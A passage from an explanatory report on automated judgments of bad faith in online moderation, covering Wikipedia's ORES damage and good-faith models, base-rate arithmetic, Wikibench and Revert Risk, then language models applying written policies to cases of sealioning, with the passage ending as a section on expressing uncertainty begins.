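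Most edits to Wikipedia appear immediately, and volunteers called patrollers check them afterwards. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, estimate that checking each day's 290,000 edits across the language editions, at ten edits a minute, would take 483 hours of work. If patrollers checked only the tenth that a model rated most suspicious, it would take about 48 hours.

As Wikipedia grew between 2005 and 2007, patrollers came to rely on earlier predictive models and template warnings, which saved them time. These tools worked well against vandals but made the site impersonal and dismissive towards newcomers, which Halfaker and Geiger blame for a steady decline in the number of editors.

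Halfaker led the team that built ORES. When the team asked patrollers what a model should detect, they learned that "damaging" covered two kinds of edit. Patrollers wanted to stop people who replace a paragraph with gibberish, but help people who damage an article by adding a useful fact in a way that breaks the site's rules. Wikipedians call the second kind good-faith damage, and it is common among new editors. The team therefore built one model to score damage and another to score good faith, so that a patroller could look for edits that scored high on both and send the people who made them advice instead of a warning.

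### What the model learned from

Volunteers labelled the training data with a tool called Wiki Labels. For each edit, they judged whether it was damaging and whether the editor had made it in good faith. The tool hid the editor's identity to reduce bias. The labels therefore record what volunteers thought of a stranger's motive after seeing one change to an article. A high goodfaith score meant that a volunteer would probably have judged the edit to be in good faith.

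Unlike a language model, ORES relied on simple measurements of an edit, called features, such as how many informal words it contained or whether the editor had an account. This could produce mistakes that no human reader would make. The developers included "ha" in their list of informal words because vandals often type laughter, so the Italian damage model penalised the ordinary Italian word for "has". Italian volunteers found the problem by collecting the model's mistakes and sorting them by type.

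The people labelling edits could not see who had made them, but the damage model received information about the editor. Halfaker and Geiger scored one edit twice, changing only whether the editor was registered. The estimated probability of damage was 6.1% for a registered editor and 8.8% for an unregistered one. An early version was much worse, which was a serious fault in a project meant to protect newcomers. When the developers changed the input so that every edit in a test set appeared to come from an anonymous or new editor, it flagged nearly all of them as damaging, and the developers had to switch to a different type of model.

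### From scores to decisions

ORES supplied scores, and other people decided what to do with them. In October 2016 Wikimedia began redesigning Recent Changes, the page where patrollers watch new edits, and added filters based on the scores. According to MediaWiki's *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, the quality filters use the damage model, and the filters are available only on wikis that the two models support. Patrollers can combine quality and intent filters with other filters.

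Each filter needs a threshold, the score above which it selects an edit. At one threshold for the English damage model, patrollers could skip 88% of edits and still catch 75% of the damaging ones, but only about one in five of the edits they checked would be damaging. That is accurate enough for a list that a person reviews, but far too inaccurate for a program that reverts every edit on the list, because about four in five of those edits would not be damaging.

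A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia wrote a similar program, PatruBOT, which automatically reverted edits whose damage score passed a threshold. The threshold was far too sensitive, and confused editors asked Halfaker's team why ORES had scored their edits badly. Spanish Wikipedians then checked the bot's decisions together and agreed that it was making too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked it. A later bot does the same job with a higher threshold.

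### The base-rate problem

In June 2016, a contributor to *Work up a stat to characterize accuracy...*, a task on Wikimedia's developer tracking site, Phabricator, asked how to explain the goodfaith model's accuracy to ordinary people. Halfaker had suggested that the model could find 95% of good-faith edits (its recall) and would be right 99.8% of the time when it labeled an edit good-faith (its precision). Neither figure directly measures how well the model detects bad faith, and both are easier to achieve when nearly all editors are sincere.

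Suppose that 200 of 10,000 edits are in bad faith. The model passes 95% of the 9,800 sincere edits, which is 9,310. If 99.8% of the edits it passes are sincere, it also passes about 19 bad-faith edits. The remaining 671 edits include 490 sincere ones and 181 in bad faith. A patroller who treated all 671 as bad-faith edits would be wrong about 73% of them.

High precision was also easy to reach, because a model that passed every edit would be right 98% of the time in this example. The improvement to 99.8% is still valuable, because it reduces bad-faith edits from one in 50 of those passed to one in 500. The remaining 671 edits contain about nine-tenths of all the bad-faith edits, so it makes sense for a person to review them.

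The general formula, where *b* is the share of all edits that are in bad faith, *r* is the recall for sincere edits and *p* is the precision, is:

share of leftover edits in bad faith = [b − r(1 − b)(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ [1 − r(1 − b) ÷ p]

The real value of *b* was probably below 4%. Halfaker and Geiger describe a set of 19,445 English edits, of which volunteers labelled 743 (3.8%) as damaging. Few bad-faith edits leave an article undamaged, so 3.8% is a rough upper limit on the share of edits made in bad faith. The table shows what the claim about the model would mean at three base rates.

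| Bad-faith edits per 10,000 | Edits left over | Sincere edits among them | Bad-faith edits among them | Share in bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 576 | 495 | 81 | 14% |
| 200 | 671 | 490 | 181 | 27% |
| 382 (the rough ceiling) | 845 | 481 | 364 | 43% |

Even at the ceiling, most of the leftover edits are sincere. The damage model's test results show the same effect with real counts. It flagged 1,125 of the 19,445 edits, but volunteers had labelled only 412 of the flagged edits (37%) as damaging. It classified 94.6% of all edits correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would have classified 96.2% correctly. Patrollers would still prefer the real model, because damage was almost ten times as common among the edits it flagged as among all edits.

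The bad-faith filters had their own thresholds, so an edit that missed the good-faith filter was not automatically labeled bad faith. Settings for Finnish Wikipedia, listed on Wikimedia Phabricator, required a precision of at least 99.5% for the good-faith filter, but only 60% for "likely" bad faith and 90% for "very likely". Up to four in ten editors in the "likely" group could therefore be sincere, and the filter would still meet its precision requirement.

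The contributor who asked about the 95% figure also wondered what the other 5% of sincere edits looked like. Harmless edits are presumably easier to recognise as sincere than harmful ones, so the edits the model missed might be the ones the team wanted. Nobody answered before the developers closed the task.

### The missing newcomers

The team building the filters ran into this problem in April 2017. It wanted to help patrollers find new editors who were damaging articles by mistake. It set the filters to a precision of at least 60% for damage and 99.5% for good faith, and found no edits on English Wikipedia that passed both.

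In *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, Halfaker, posting as Halfak (2017), recommended less strict thresholds. His colleagues readily agreed to lower the good-faith filter to 99%. For damage, he proposed a threshold that would catch 75% of damaging edits. The user jmatazzoni objected that only about 20% of the edits it selected would be damaging, which is not what most people mean by "likely", and suggested raising that share to 45%. Halfaker replied that patrollers care more about how much of the damage they catch.

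The looser settings did return some edits. Halfaker checked 30 by hand and found that 19 (63%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 80%) were damaging in some way. But his count covered only damage, so it does not show how many of those 19 editors were sincere, or whether the filters found the right people.

The results were probably empty because the two models had learned nearly the same thing. Wikimedia's *ORES* reports a "huge (inverse) correlation" between their scores and suggests that people tend to think of good faith as one minus damage. If this were exactly true, an edit with a damage score of 0.9 would always have a good-faith score of 0.1, and no edit could score highly on both. The page presents the correlation as a reason to replace the two scores with one, but the correlation could also mean that the features were too crude to separate a clumsy edit from a malicious one, or that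 volunteers had misunderstood the question about intent.

The last of these seems to have happened on Serbian Wikipedia, where the goodfaith model was unusable. In 2019 Halfaker posted about 450 edits that volunteers had labelled as bad faith and asked Serbian editors to review them. More than half of the first edits they checked seemed sincere. Many of the doubtful labels came from one volunteer, who may have labelled more edits than others, and Halfaker wondered whether there was some confusion about what "goodfaith" meant. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate srwiki goodfaith model, why is it so bad?*, a full re-review cut the number of bad-faith labels from 447 to 151. The retrained model became one of the best goodfaith models in ORES, while the damage model barely improved.

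The Serbian result shows how much a model that judges intent depends on how the people labelling the data understand the question. It does not show that the new model was good at detecting sincerity, because the developers measured its performance against the new labels, and more consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are correct.

### Wikibench

Wiki Labels gave each edit to a single volunteer, who had nobody to discuss it with. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) tested a more collaborative method on English Wikipedia. Twelve editors labelled edits for damage and intent over a week, mostly during their normal patrolling. They could mark a label as low confidence, see and discuss each other's labels, and change a shared "primary" label, which was supposed to reflect consensus rather than a majority vote.

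The editors labelled 757 edits, and the primary labels classed 61% as damaging and 48% as bad faith. These figures don't represent Wikipedia as a whole, because patrollers tend to look at suspicious edits, and the participants attached a warning to the data saying so. But the gap between the two figures means that at least 13% of the edits were damaging but made in good faith. That is at least a fifth of the damaging edits, so these editors clearly did not treat all damage as bad faith.

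Kuo and colleagues also kept the individual labels and used them to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. If editors disagreed and many had low confidence, the edit was probably ambiguous, but if they disagreed with high confidence, they probably had different standards. In one case of the second kind, an edit had split a link in two. Some editors called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought the guideline was optional and the edit made the article easier to read. A single label would have hidden this dispute, and more information about the edit would probably not have settled it. On most edits, though, the labelers agreed and were confident.

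To compare Wikibench with Wiki Labels, the researchers had the participants use Wikibench to relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wiki Labels. The primary label changed on 33 of them. The damage label changed on 27 edits and the intent label on 18, so both must have changed on 12. Five other editors, who had seen neither set of labels, then discussed the 33 edits and tended to agree with the Wikibench labels.

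The researchers deliberately chose 30 edits that the original volunteer was unsure about, 30 whose damage label did not match what had happened to the edit on Wikipedia, and only 30 from the rest, so the result does not mean that a fifth of all the original intent labels were mistaken. Choosing the second group for mismatched damage labels may also explain why damage labels changed more often than intent labels. The result still suggests that a single volunteer's label is a poor guide to what a group would decide about a doubtful edit.

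Discussion can also lead people to agree for the wrong reasons. One participant worried that, with everyone's labels visible, less experienced editors would follow the "big guys". But participants sometimes had knowledge that others needed. One editor initially saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a coffee product. After a participant from Singapore left a note, the editor realised that the company logo made the picture a copyright violation.

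The participants also rewrote the definitions after an argument about whether adding too many links counts as damage. The original instructions asked only whether someone had saved the edit in good or bad faith. The new definition counts an edit as good faith if it is "reasonably plausible" that the editor meant to improve the article. It also makes good faith the default, as many forums do.

This changes what a model trained on the labels would estimate. Suppose an editor thinks that an odd change to a date was probably a prank but could easily have been a mistake. The editor would say no if asked whether the change was sincere, but yes if asked whether sincerity is reasonably plausible. The new definition suits a community that would rather forgive a prank than drive away a newcomer. But a goodfaith score of 0.9 would then mean a 90% chance that editors would give someone the benefit of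 the doubt, and the chance that the person was sincere could be much lower.

### The move to Revert Risk

Wikimedia's newer model, Revert Risk, instead estimates the probability that someone will revert an edit. It was trained on Wikipedia's record of past reverts. The developers treat each revert as an "implicit annotation", so nobody has to label edits by hand.

The main reason was upkeep. In a September mailing-list discussion, Chris (2023), writing for Wikimedia's machine-learning team, explained that years of building a separate set of models for each wiki had covered only about 33 of 330 wikis. A single model that works in any language could serve the rest. His colleague Luca Toscano added that most of the damage and goodfaith models used years-old data and had never been retrained, and that almost nobody had asked about them for nearly two years.

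Halfaker, who had left Wikimedia by then, objected that the change would lose the distinction between intentional and unintentional damage, and that reverts are a poor signal of either. Another participant, Samuel Klein, suggested a single model as a possible compromise, with separate estimates of intent, damage and the chance of a revert. Klein pointed out that the chance of a revert depends partly on how active other editors are and what norms they follow.

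Wikimedia's *ORES* page says that Revert Risk beats the old damage model in almost all scenarios when the damage score is used to predict reverts. Kuo and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared both models with their editors' damage labels. They used AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The old model scored 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79.

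These findings are compatible, because one test measures against what patrollers did and the other against what editors think they should have done. The second test is closer to what a patroller needs, but the gap is modest and comes from one unrepresentative set of edits labelled by a dozen people. It also concerns only damage. Kuo and colleagues did not test whether either model could identify sincere editors, and Revert Risk is not designed to.

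In one of their examples, an editor removed vandalism from an article, and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert Risk correctly gave the editor's repair a high chance of being reverted, but ORES and the participants both classed the repair as harmless. A patroller who used Revert Risk to look for vandalism could have investigated the person who was removing it.

As of 2026, Wikimedia classes the goodfaith models as deprecated, so it will not retrain them or extend them to new wikis, but it has promised not to remove them without consulting the community. They now run on a newer system called Lift Wing. When part of that system failed in February 2026, someone reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that the Recent Changes filters had stopped working, so people evidently still used them. Later that year, Wikimedia published new documentation for the older family of models that includes goodfaith,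 according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Generate OpenAPI descriptions for Lift Wing APIs*.

Revert Risk, which predicts whether an edit will be reverted, is spreading mainly to Wikipedias that never had the older models or their predictions about intent. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WE 1.3.4 Roll out Revert Risk Filters to Wikis* describes a plan to add the filters to more than 150 Wikipedias, with thresholds that keep false positives below 15%.

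### Learning from past enforcement

A model that predicts past enforcement has advantages. Editors revert many edits every day in every language, so developers have plenty of data to keep the model up to date as habits change. The prediction is also easy to check, because the edit history shows whether somebody reverted an edit but not whether its author was sincere. For a small Wikipedia with two part-time patrollers and no labelled data, a forecast of reverts is much better than nothing.

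The disadvantage is that a revert does not come with a reason. Patrollers revert vandalism, honest mistakes, matters of taste and edits by people they are quarrelling with, and the record looks the same in each case. The Reddit logs had a similar problem, because treating the last moderator as correct could reward a model for predicting who acted last. Patrollers can also usually see who made an edit, which Wiki Labels deliberately hid. If they revert newcomers too readily, a model trained on those reverts will learn that newcomers' edits probably need reverting. Patrollers who follow its scores will then check and revert more newcomers' edits, and those reverts can become training data for the next version.

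Hand labels also contain mistakes and prejudices, as the Serbian model showed. But volunteers could repair that model by going back to 447 answers and asking the same question again. A revert has no such answer to recheck, because nobody asked the patroller about intent.

A forum that trained a model on its old bans would face the same choice. The model would estimate how likely the moderators were to ban someone like Colin, who kept politely asking for evidence about a cycle lane. That estimate could help them sort a long queue of reports. But if the moderators had often mistaken persistent, sincere people for sealions, the model would predict bans most accurately by repeating their mistake. To check for this, the forum would need people to label some cases for sincerity, separately from the decision to ban, and Wikipedia's experience suggests that they would have to keep labelling new ones.

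## How do language models apply a rule against bad faith?

A forum can give a language model its written policy as instructions and ask it to apply the policy to a case, without training the model on old bans. Researchers call this approach policy-as-prompt. If the forum changes its definition of sealioning, it can edit a sentence of the policy, whereas Wikipedia's developers would have needed new labels and a retrained model. The model can also return an explanation with its decision, so moderators get a stated reason for suspecting Colin, not just a score.

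### From policy to decision

Suppose Ines's report goes to an AI moderator. The forum's software puts together a prompt that begins with the policy, which might forbid bad-faith questions and require moderators to presume good faith until they have a concrete reason not to. The software adds the message Ines reported and any context the forum supplies. The prompt also specifies that the answer must contain a decision ("remove", "keep" or "unsure"), the rule that supports it and a short explanation. The software then carries out the model's decision or passes it to a person.

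According to Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a large model is often too slow and expensive to check every post, so large services typically save it for ambiguous cases such as sarcasm and complex harassment, which smaller models handle badly. This is a sensible use of money, but a smaller model may find nothing wrong with a series of polite questions, so the larger model might never receive Colin's messages unless somebody complained.

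Instructions other than the forum's policy also affect the model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models rank instructions by priority, with the model developer's above the forum's. Even a forum rule that looks firm is therefore added to a set of instructions that the forum did not write and may not be able to inspect.

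A prompt can also contradict itself. The one in *@GrokSet* begins with a definition of trolling that excludes sincere persistence and a warning that one insult or challenging question is not enough. But under the decision rules further down, the model must answer "yes" if the conversation contains sarcasm, bad-faith questions or clear misinformation, or if somebody means to provoke or annoy. Ines's remark that Colin would know the answer if he had opened the report could count as sarcasm, so a model could label their thread as trolling because of her. The label applies to the whole conversation and does not identify the troll.

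In a second step, the model assigns each trolling conversation to one category, such as baiting, derailment or sealioning. The researchers used these labels to study how people talk to Grok, the language model on the social network X, not to punish anyone. They do not report how many conversations the model labelled as sealioning or whether people checked those labels.

A forum can easily misjudge whether a change to its prompt has worked, because a model's explanations may change when its decisions don't. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves. Adding definitions of hostile and friendly uses to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The systems included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are no longer current, but a forum can check any model for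 the same problem. If it adds a paragraph about sealioning to its prompt and the explanations begin to mention exhaustion, it still needs to count how many decisions have changed.

### Policies mention intent, but detectors mostly ignore it

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, compared platforms' policies on hate speech and cyberbullying with the software researchers have built to detect such abuse. In May 2024 the policies of X, Instagram and TikTok all referred to intent. Instagram, for example, might allow people to share hate speech to challenge it, but asked them to make that intention clear.

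Research on detection paid much less attention to intent. Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive posts. Only 20 mentioned intent in connection with labelling, and only 15 gave labellers any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Three papers did both and also asked who the target was. Among 168 papers on detection algorithms, 16 used information about the user and two took account of a policy or rules. ToxicBERT, a widely used classifier, flagged a sentence as a threat even though the speaker was joking about killing a housemate who leaves the dishes again.

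The review covers papers up to early 2024, and many of the detectors in them only sorted posts into fixed categories. Policy-as-prompt partly addresses this limitation by giving the model the policy's wording about intent. But a model given a rule against bad faith and one polite question still has no more evidence of the asker's aim than ToxicBERT would have had.

### One post, the whole thread or the user's history

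If the AI moderator receives only Colin's last message, "So there is no evidence for the road itself?", it could read the question as a fair summary, a request for correction or a taunt. The message doesn't show that Colin has asked five other questions or that Ines has said she is finished. Supplying only one post reveals little about anyone, but it makes the decision depend on wording and tone.

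The whole thread contains all six requests, Ines's answers and her departure. It also shows that she never answered Colin's question about Harbour Road. The loss of privacy is small on a public forum, although the forum may now be sending Ines's messages to an outside company as well as Colin's. The greater risk is prejudgment, because a model could treat Ines's irritation as evidence of Colin's motive rather than of the burden on her, especially if the software also includes her report accusing him of sealioning.

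More context does not always improve a model's decisions. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared how language models and crowds of human raters labeled comments on news sites as toxic or not. Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of the harmless comments with no "you" or related word such as "your", and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Changing "you" to "they" in harmless replies further down a thread cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the pronoun itself was partly responsible.

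Replies contain "you" more often as a conversation goes on, so Haiku's labels made long exchanges appear to grow more toxic, although the human labels showed a slight decline. Yue and Vance thought showing Haiku the preceding comment might help, since it would reveal that "you" was just part of a reply. With that context, however, the gap between Haiku's trend and the human one among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of the thread. Human raters who saw the preceding comment, by contrast, called 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, while raters who had not seen it called 7.2% of the same replies toxic.

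The study measured toxicity rather than sincerity, and it supplied only one earlier comment from each thread. But sealioning usually happens in long exchanges in which one person keeps addressing another, so a forum should test whether its model becomes more suspicious of anyone who repeatedly addresses the same person.

Colin's history could be the most useful evidence, because it would show whether he treats other people the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest that software could retrieve relevant past interactions while the model considers a case. They also warn that giving annotators more context raises privacy concerns, and giving it to a model raises similar ones. To settle a complaint about a cycle lane, the forum might process years of posts in which Colin has mentioned his health, religion or divorce.

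Colin's history could also prejudice the decision. If a moderator once warned him by mistake, the warning will look like evidence against him, and each mistaken sanction will make the next more likely. A search for posts that resemble the reported one would tend to find his other questions and miss the replies where he wrote "thanks, that makes sense". Having the model decide first from the thread alone could limit both problems. If the answer is "unsure", the software could then look for specific facts, such as whether Colin has repeated a question after receiving an answer and whether he has ever accepted one. No published experiment seems to have tested how much a user's history improves a model's judgments of sincerity, so a forum that used it would reduce its users' privacy without knowing how much the judgments would improve.

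### Asking people about their purpose

Wang and colleagues propose another source of evidence, a prompt that invites people to say what a post is for when they are about to publish it. They argue that the answer could be reliable evidence of intent and that the question would make people think before posting. They cite earlier research in which similar interruptions reduced offensive language and the sharing of misinformation.

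The answers would probably help most with honest people whom others might misunderstand. Someone quoting a slur to criticise it could say so, and someone writing satire could label it. But a sealion already claims to be curious, and would make the same claim on a form. The research shows that interruptions can change what people post, but it doesn't show that people describe their motives truthfully.

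The answer could still be useful later, when it can be compared with the person's conduct. Suppose Colin writes that he wants to know whether the hospital figures cover Harbour Road, and somebody posts those figures. His stated purpose counts in his favour if he thanks them and stops, but against him if he immediately demands something else. A forum could ask for a purpose only after several unanswered or repeated questions, so that everyone else isn't interrupted.

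### Tests of sincerity, sarcasm and trolling

There appears to be no public benchmark that tests language models on conversations people have labelled for sealioning. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the same criteria for bad faith as their human coders and asked for a one-word answer on each of 397 replies to posts on X. The table shows the results.

| | People said good faith | People said bad faith |
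|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 said good faith | 103 | 19 |
| ChatGPT-4 said bad faith | 23 | 252 |

ChatGPT-4 agreed with the final human labels on 89% of the replies, while the first two coders agreed with each other on 87.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performed as well as a human coder, but these figures measure different things. When the first two coders disagreed, a third sided with one of them, so the first two must have matched the final labels about 94% of the time on average. Comparing that 94% with the model's 89% is unfair to the model, since the coders' own votes helped decide the labels. A fair test would compare both the model and a new coder with labels that neither had influenced.

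ChatGPT-4 missed 7% of the replies that people considered bad faith and wrongly flagged 18% of those they considered good faith. As on Wikipedia, wrong flags matter more where bad faith is rare. If 5% of replies were in bad faith and the error rates stayed the same, nearly four in five flagged replies would be in good faith.

Current models may well do better than ChatGPT-4, but a higher score on this test would not show that they can recognise sealioning. The criteria count a sarcastic or dismissive tone as bad faith, and neither the model nor the coders saw the wider conversation, so a model could score very well by detecting rudeness.

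Researchers have tested language models on sarcasm much more thoroughly than on bad faith. *RAM-SD* (2026), which summarizes earlier evaluations, describes language models as the best available systems for detecting sarcasm, though still sensitive to the wording of prompts and weaker on cultural nuance. Separating the parts of the problem seems to help. The system in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) uses different agents to assess the literal meaning, the context, what people would normally expect and what the speaker intends. It outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

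Language models that detect sarcasm well may still miss sealioning. Sarcastic people usually leave clues because they want their audience to notice that they don't mean what they say, whereas sealions want to seem sincere.

The design of a sarcasm benchmark suggests how to test for sealioning. *PragMatch* (2026) pairs each image with a sarcastic caption, a literal one and one that simply doesn't match the picture. A model that treats every mismatch as sarcasm will get the third caption wrong. A sealioning benchmark could likewise pair an insincere questioner with a sincere person who asks just as many questions, and with someone who repeats a question because the reply missed the point. A model that only counted questions would fail. Researchers could recruit some participants who wanted an answer and instruct others to waste people's time. The labels would then be based on known aims rather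 than an observer's suspicion, although the participants told to waste time might not behave quite like real sealions.

### How much the wording and the model matter

Small changes to a prompt can affect decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models respond to formatting, length and the position of information, and warns that a minor rewording of a policy can change the decision on the same post. In the "you" study, for example, Yue and Vance asked Haiku, a current model, either to choose between four levels of toxicity or to give a score from 0 to 100 under a different definition. The scoring version distorted the trend less than half as much as the four-level version, even when they set it to flag about as many comments.

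The choice of model also affects which mistakes a forum makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. One small model flagged 85% of the harmless items, while another missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are old, and the more recent GPT-5.4 mini was much more accurate, flagging 10% of harmless items and missing 19% of harmful ones. The benchmarks do not test for sealioning, but the results are a good reason to count false flags and misses separately. A forum worried about silencing Colin might reasonably choose a different model from one worried about abandoning Ines.

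### Two models, one policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on how current models interpret a platform's rules. The study used 4,000 Bluesky posts: 1,000 chosen at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as breaking its policy, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled their disagreements.

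The researchers then gave models different amounts of the policy. The shortest version only defined the labels, such as "rude" or "threat". Longer versions added the principles behind the policy, detailed rules for applying it, or both, and the full version had 177 rules in about 3,000 words. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from an automated service that labels sexual and violent material. Adding them roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and brought the models' judgments closer to the human ones.

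With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 did best on the random posts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemini found two-thirds of the posts that the researchers considered unsafe, and slightly more than half of the posts it flagged were unsafe. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so these scores depend on about 27 posts. But the models also found most of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had missed in the set of posts similar to those it had labelled, so its system could clearly be much better.

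Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually assigned the same label. To examine their disagreements, Majumdar and colleagues asked both models to justify their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already labelled and to quote the policy. When the models agreed on a label, they tended to cite the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it.

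Some of this difference is inevitable, because a model that has labelled a post as rude will quote the rule about rudeness. The result therefore does not establish that different readings of the policy caused the disagreements, but it does show that a relevant quotation is weak evidence that the policy required a decision. In Colin's case, one model could accurately quote the ban on wearing people down and another the presumption of good faith.

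Two of the researchers then judged the disagreements, choosing for each post whether Gemma's decision was better, Qwen's was better, both were acceptable or neither was. Their agreement was low, with the kappa of 0.27 mentioned earlier. The formula for kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 40% of cases by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.27 means they agreed on about 56%. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

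The low figure of 0.27 comes only from posts on which two models had already disagreed, and people found those posts hard too, so it does not apply to moderation in general. When the researchers labelled the whole benchmark, their kappa was 0.813. Disagreement between models may therefore be an easy way to find contested cases. Agreement is less informative, because models can make the same mistake. For example, all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged comments containing "you" too often.

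The Bluesky study is limited as evidence about judging bad faith because its labels include rudeness but not insincerity, and because people and models judged each post without its thread. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the conversation matters particularly for judging rudeness, and it would matter even more for sealioning.

A forum could also give a model examples instead of a rule. *Case as Judge* proposes deciding each new case by a vote among the labels of sufficiently similar past cases, so that moderators can change the policy by relabelling old cases. In the Bluesky study, typical examples of each violation worked about as well as the written policy for Gemini 3.5 (0.59 against 0.60), but cost nearly three times as much. Choosing the past posts most similar to the new one worked worse, because models flagged too many posts, often as rude. A forum should be especially careful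 with this method for sealioning, since polite questions from sincere and insincere people look much the same.

### Can a model only look backward?

Neumann and colleagues object that volunteer moderators may lose expertise if a model does their work under policy-as-prompt. Moderators learn about a community by applying its rules and arguing over difficult cases, and they use what they learn to revise the rules. They may also start rewriting the rules to suit the model, so that the community's norms come to depend partly on what the model can apply.

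Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI "can only look backward", because a model's decisions reflect past language rather than how a community uses words now. They argue for this claim but do not test it. It is partly right, since a model learns from text written before a certain date and may misunderstand a joke or trolling tactic that appeared last week. If members of a forum start using "just curious" as a sarcastic catchphrase, an AI moderator may still treat it as sincere.

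A forum can explain a new catchphrase in the prompt, add recent examples or supply a thread from that morning, and the model can use this information without retraining. The Bluesky results show that the text of a policy affects what models flag. Human moderators also rely on past experience, and one who has been away for a month may not understand the catchphrase either.

A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. A forum can update the prompt only after someone notices that a word or tactic has changed, and people who no longer handle cases are less likely to notice. The forum could reduce this risk by having its moderators regularly decide a sample of cases themselves, including ones the model rates as easy.

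The model can also change while the policy stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that companies' models treated sensitive topics differently from one another and that their behaviour changed over time without documentation. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in company policy, a software update or random variation. A forum that rents a model may therefore start getting different decisions about people like Colin without having changed its own policy. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases every month would reveal such a change.

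### Who is wrongly judged insincere?

An AI moderator that is accurate on average can still make most of its mistakes about the same people. Chance and Chang found that no system reliably matched the judgments of annotators from the communities concerned, and that all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general ones. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its writer belonged to the group. A real moderator often could not know this, so some of the gap may come from missing information rather than prejudice, though losing a harmless post affects the writer the same way in either case.

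There seems to be no comparable test of whether AI moderators wrongly accuse second-language writers, autistic people or political minorities of bad faith. Majumdar and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the models' different readings disadvantaged any group. Each of these groups could plausibly be misjudged. A second-language writer might repeat a question because the answer was hard to follow. Some autistic people might ask for more precision than others expect, or leave out the courtesies that show they have accepted an answer. Someone with an unpopular opinion is likely to receive more irritated replies, which a model could mistake for evidence of provocation.

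These are hypotheses, and the errors could run the other way. A model might excuse clumsy English more readily than an impatient moderator would. Researchers could test this by giving a model pairs of threads that differ in only one respect, as Halfaker and Geiger did with a Wikipedia edit. They could write Colin's same questions in fluent or hesitant English, or swap his politics and Ines's. Forums should be wary of adding personal details to a prompt to prevent such errors. Telling a model that Colin is autistic might lead it to interpret his persistence more generously, but he would have to disclose a diagnosis to get a fair hearing.

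### One reading applied everywhere

If a thousand people like Colin each posted on a different forum, and 40% of competent moderators would sanction such a person, human moderators would sanction about 400 of them. If every forum instead used the same perfectly consistent model with the same policy, the model would sanction either all thousand or none. If all thousand were sincere, the human moderators would make about 400 mistakes, and the model would make either none or 1,000. The model's consistency doesn't show which, because a model can apply a doubtful reading of "bad faith" as consistently as a sound one.

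A person who falls out with one forum's moderators can usually try another forum, and a second moderator may notice what the first overlooked. If both forums use the same model, that person may face the same suspicion on both, and asking the model again is not much of a second opinion.

The reply is that consistency is a form of fairness. Two people who behave the same way should be treated the same, and Colin's ban should not depend on which moderator was on duty when Ines reported him. People can also learn what a consistent moderator will accept. Mistakes become easier to find and fix, because a forum that discovers a bad pattern can correct it for everyone instead of having to persuade a thousand moderators individually.

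This is a strong reply to the complaint that a machine should not decide such cases, since the alternative is partly a matter of chance. But treating like cases alike requires a judgment about which differences matter. A model that always flags a harmless comment containing "you" and always passes the same comment with "they" is predictable but unfair. Models are also not perfectly consistent. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label about 60,000 comments a second time, its answer changed on 2.4% of them.

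Consistency is most valuable when a community has chosen the interpretation of the rule that the model applies. A debating forum might tolerate almost any number of questions from a member, while a support group for bereaved parents might step in after two. Each can treat its own members consistently without agreeing with the other. Policy-as-prompt makes this easy in principle, because each forum can write its own instructions.

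A forum can test whether the model follows those instructions. It could run the same hundred threads under its own policy and under one that reverses the choice between protecting questioners and protecting their targets. If nearly all the decisions on contested threads stay the same, the model is applying a reading the forum did not choose, and editing the policy will do little to change it.

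## How should an AI moderator express uncertainty?

Suppose the forum's AI moderator labels the cycle-lane thread "sealioning, confidence 0.6". The 0.6 could have three causes. The model may lack a relevant fact, such as whether Colin has put the same questions to other people. Or it may have every relevant fact, and competent moderators would still disagree about whether six polite questions are too many. Or somebody may have tuned the system to be cautious because a mistake would do serious harm.

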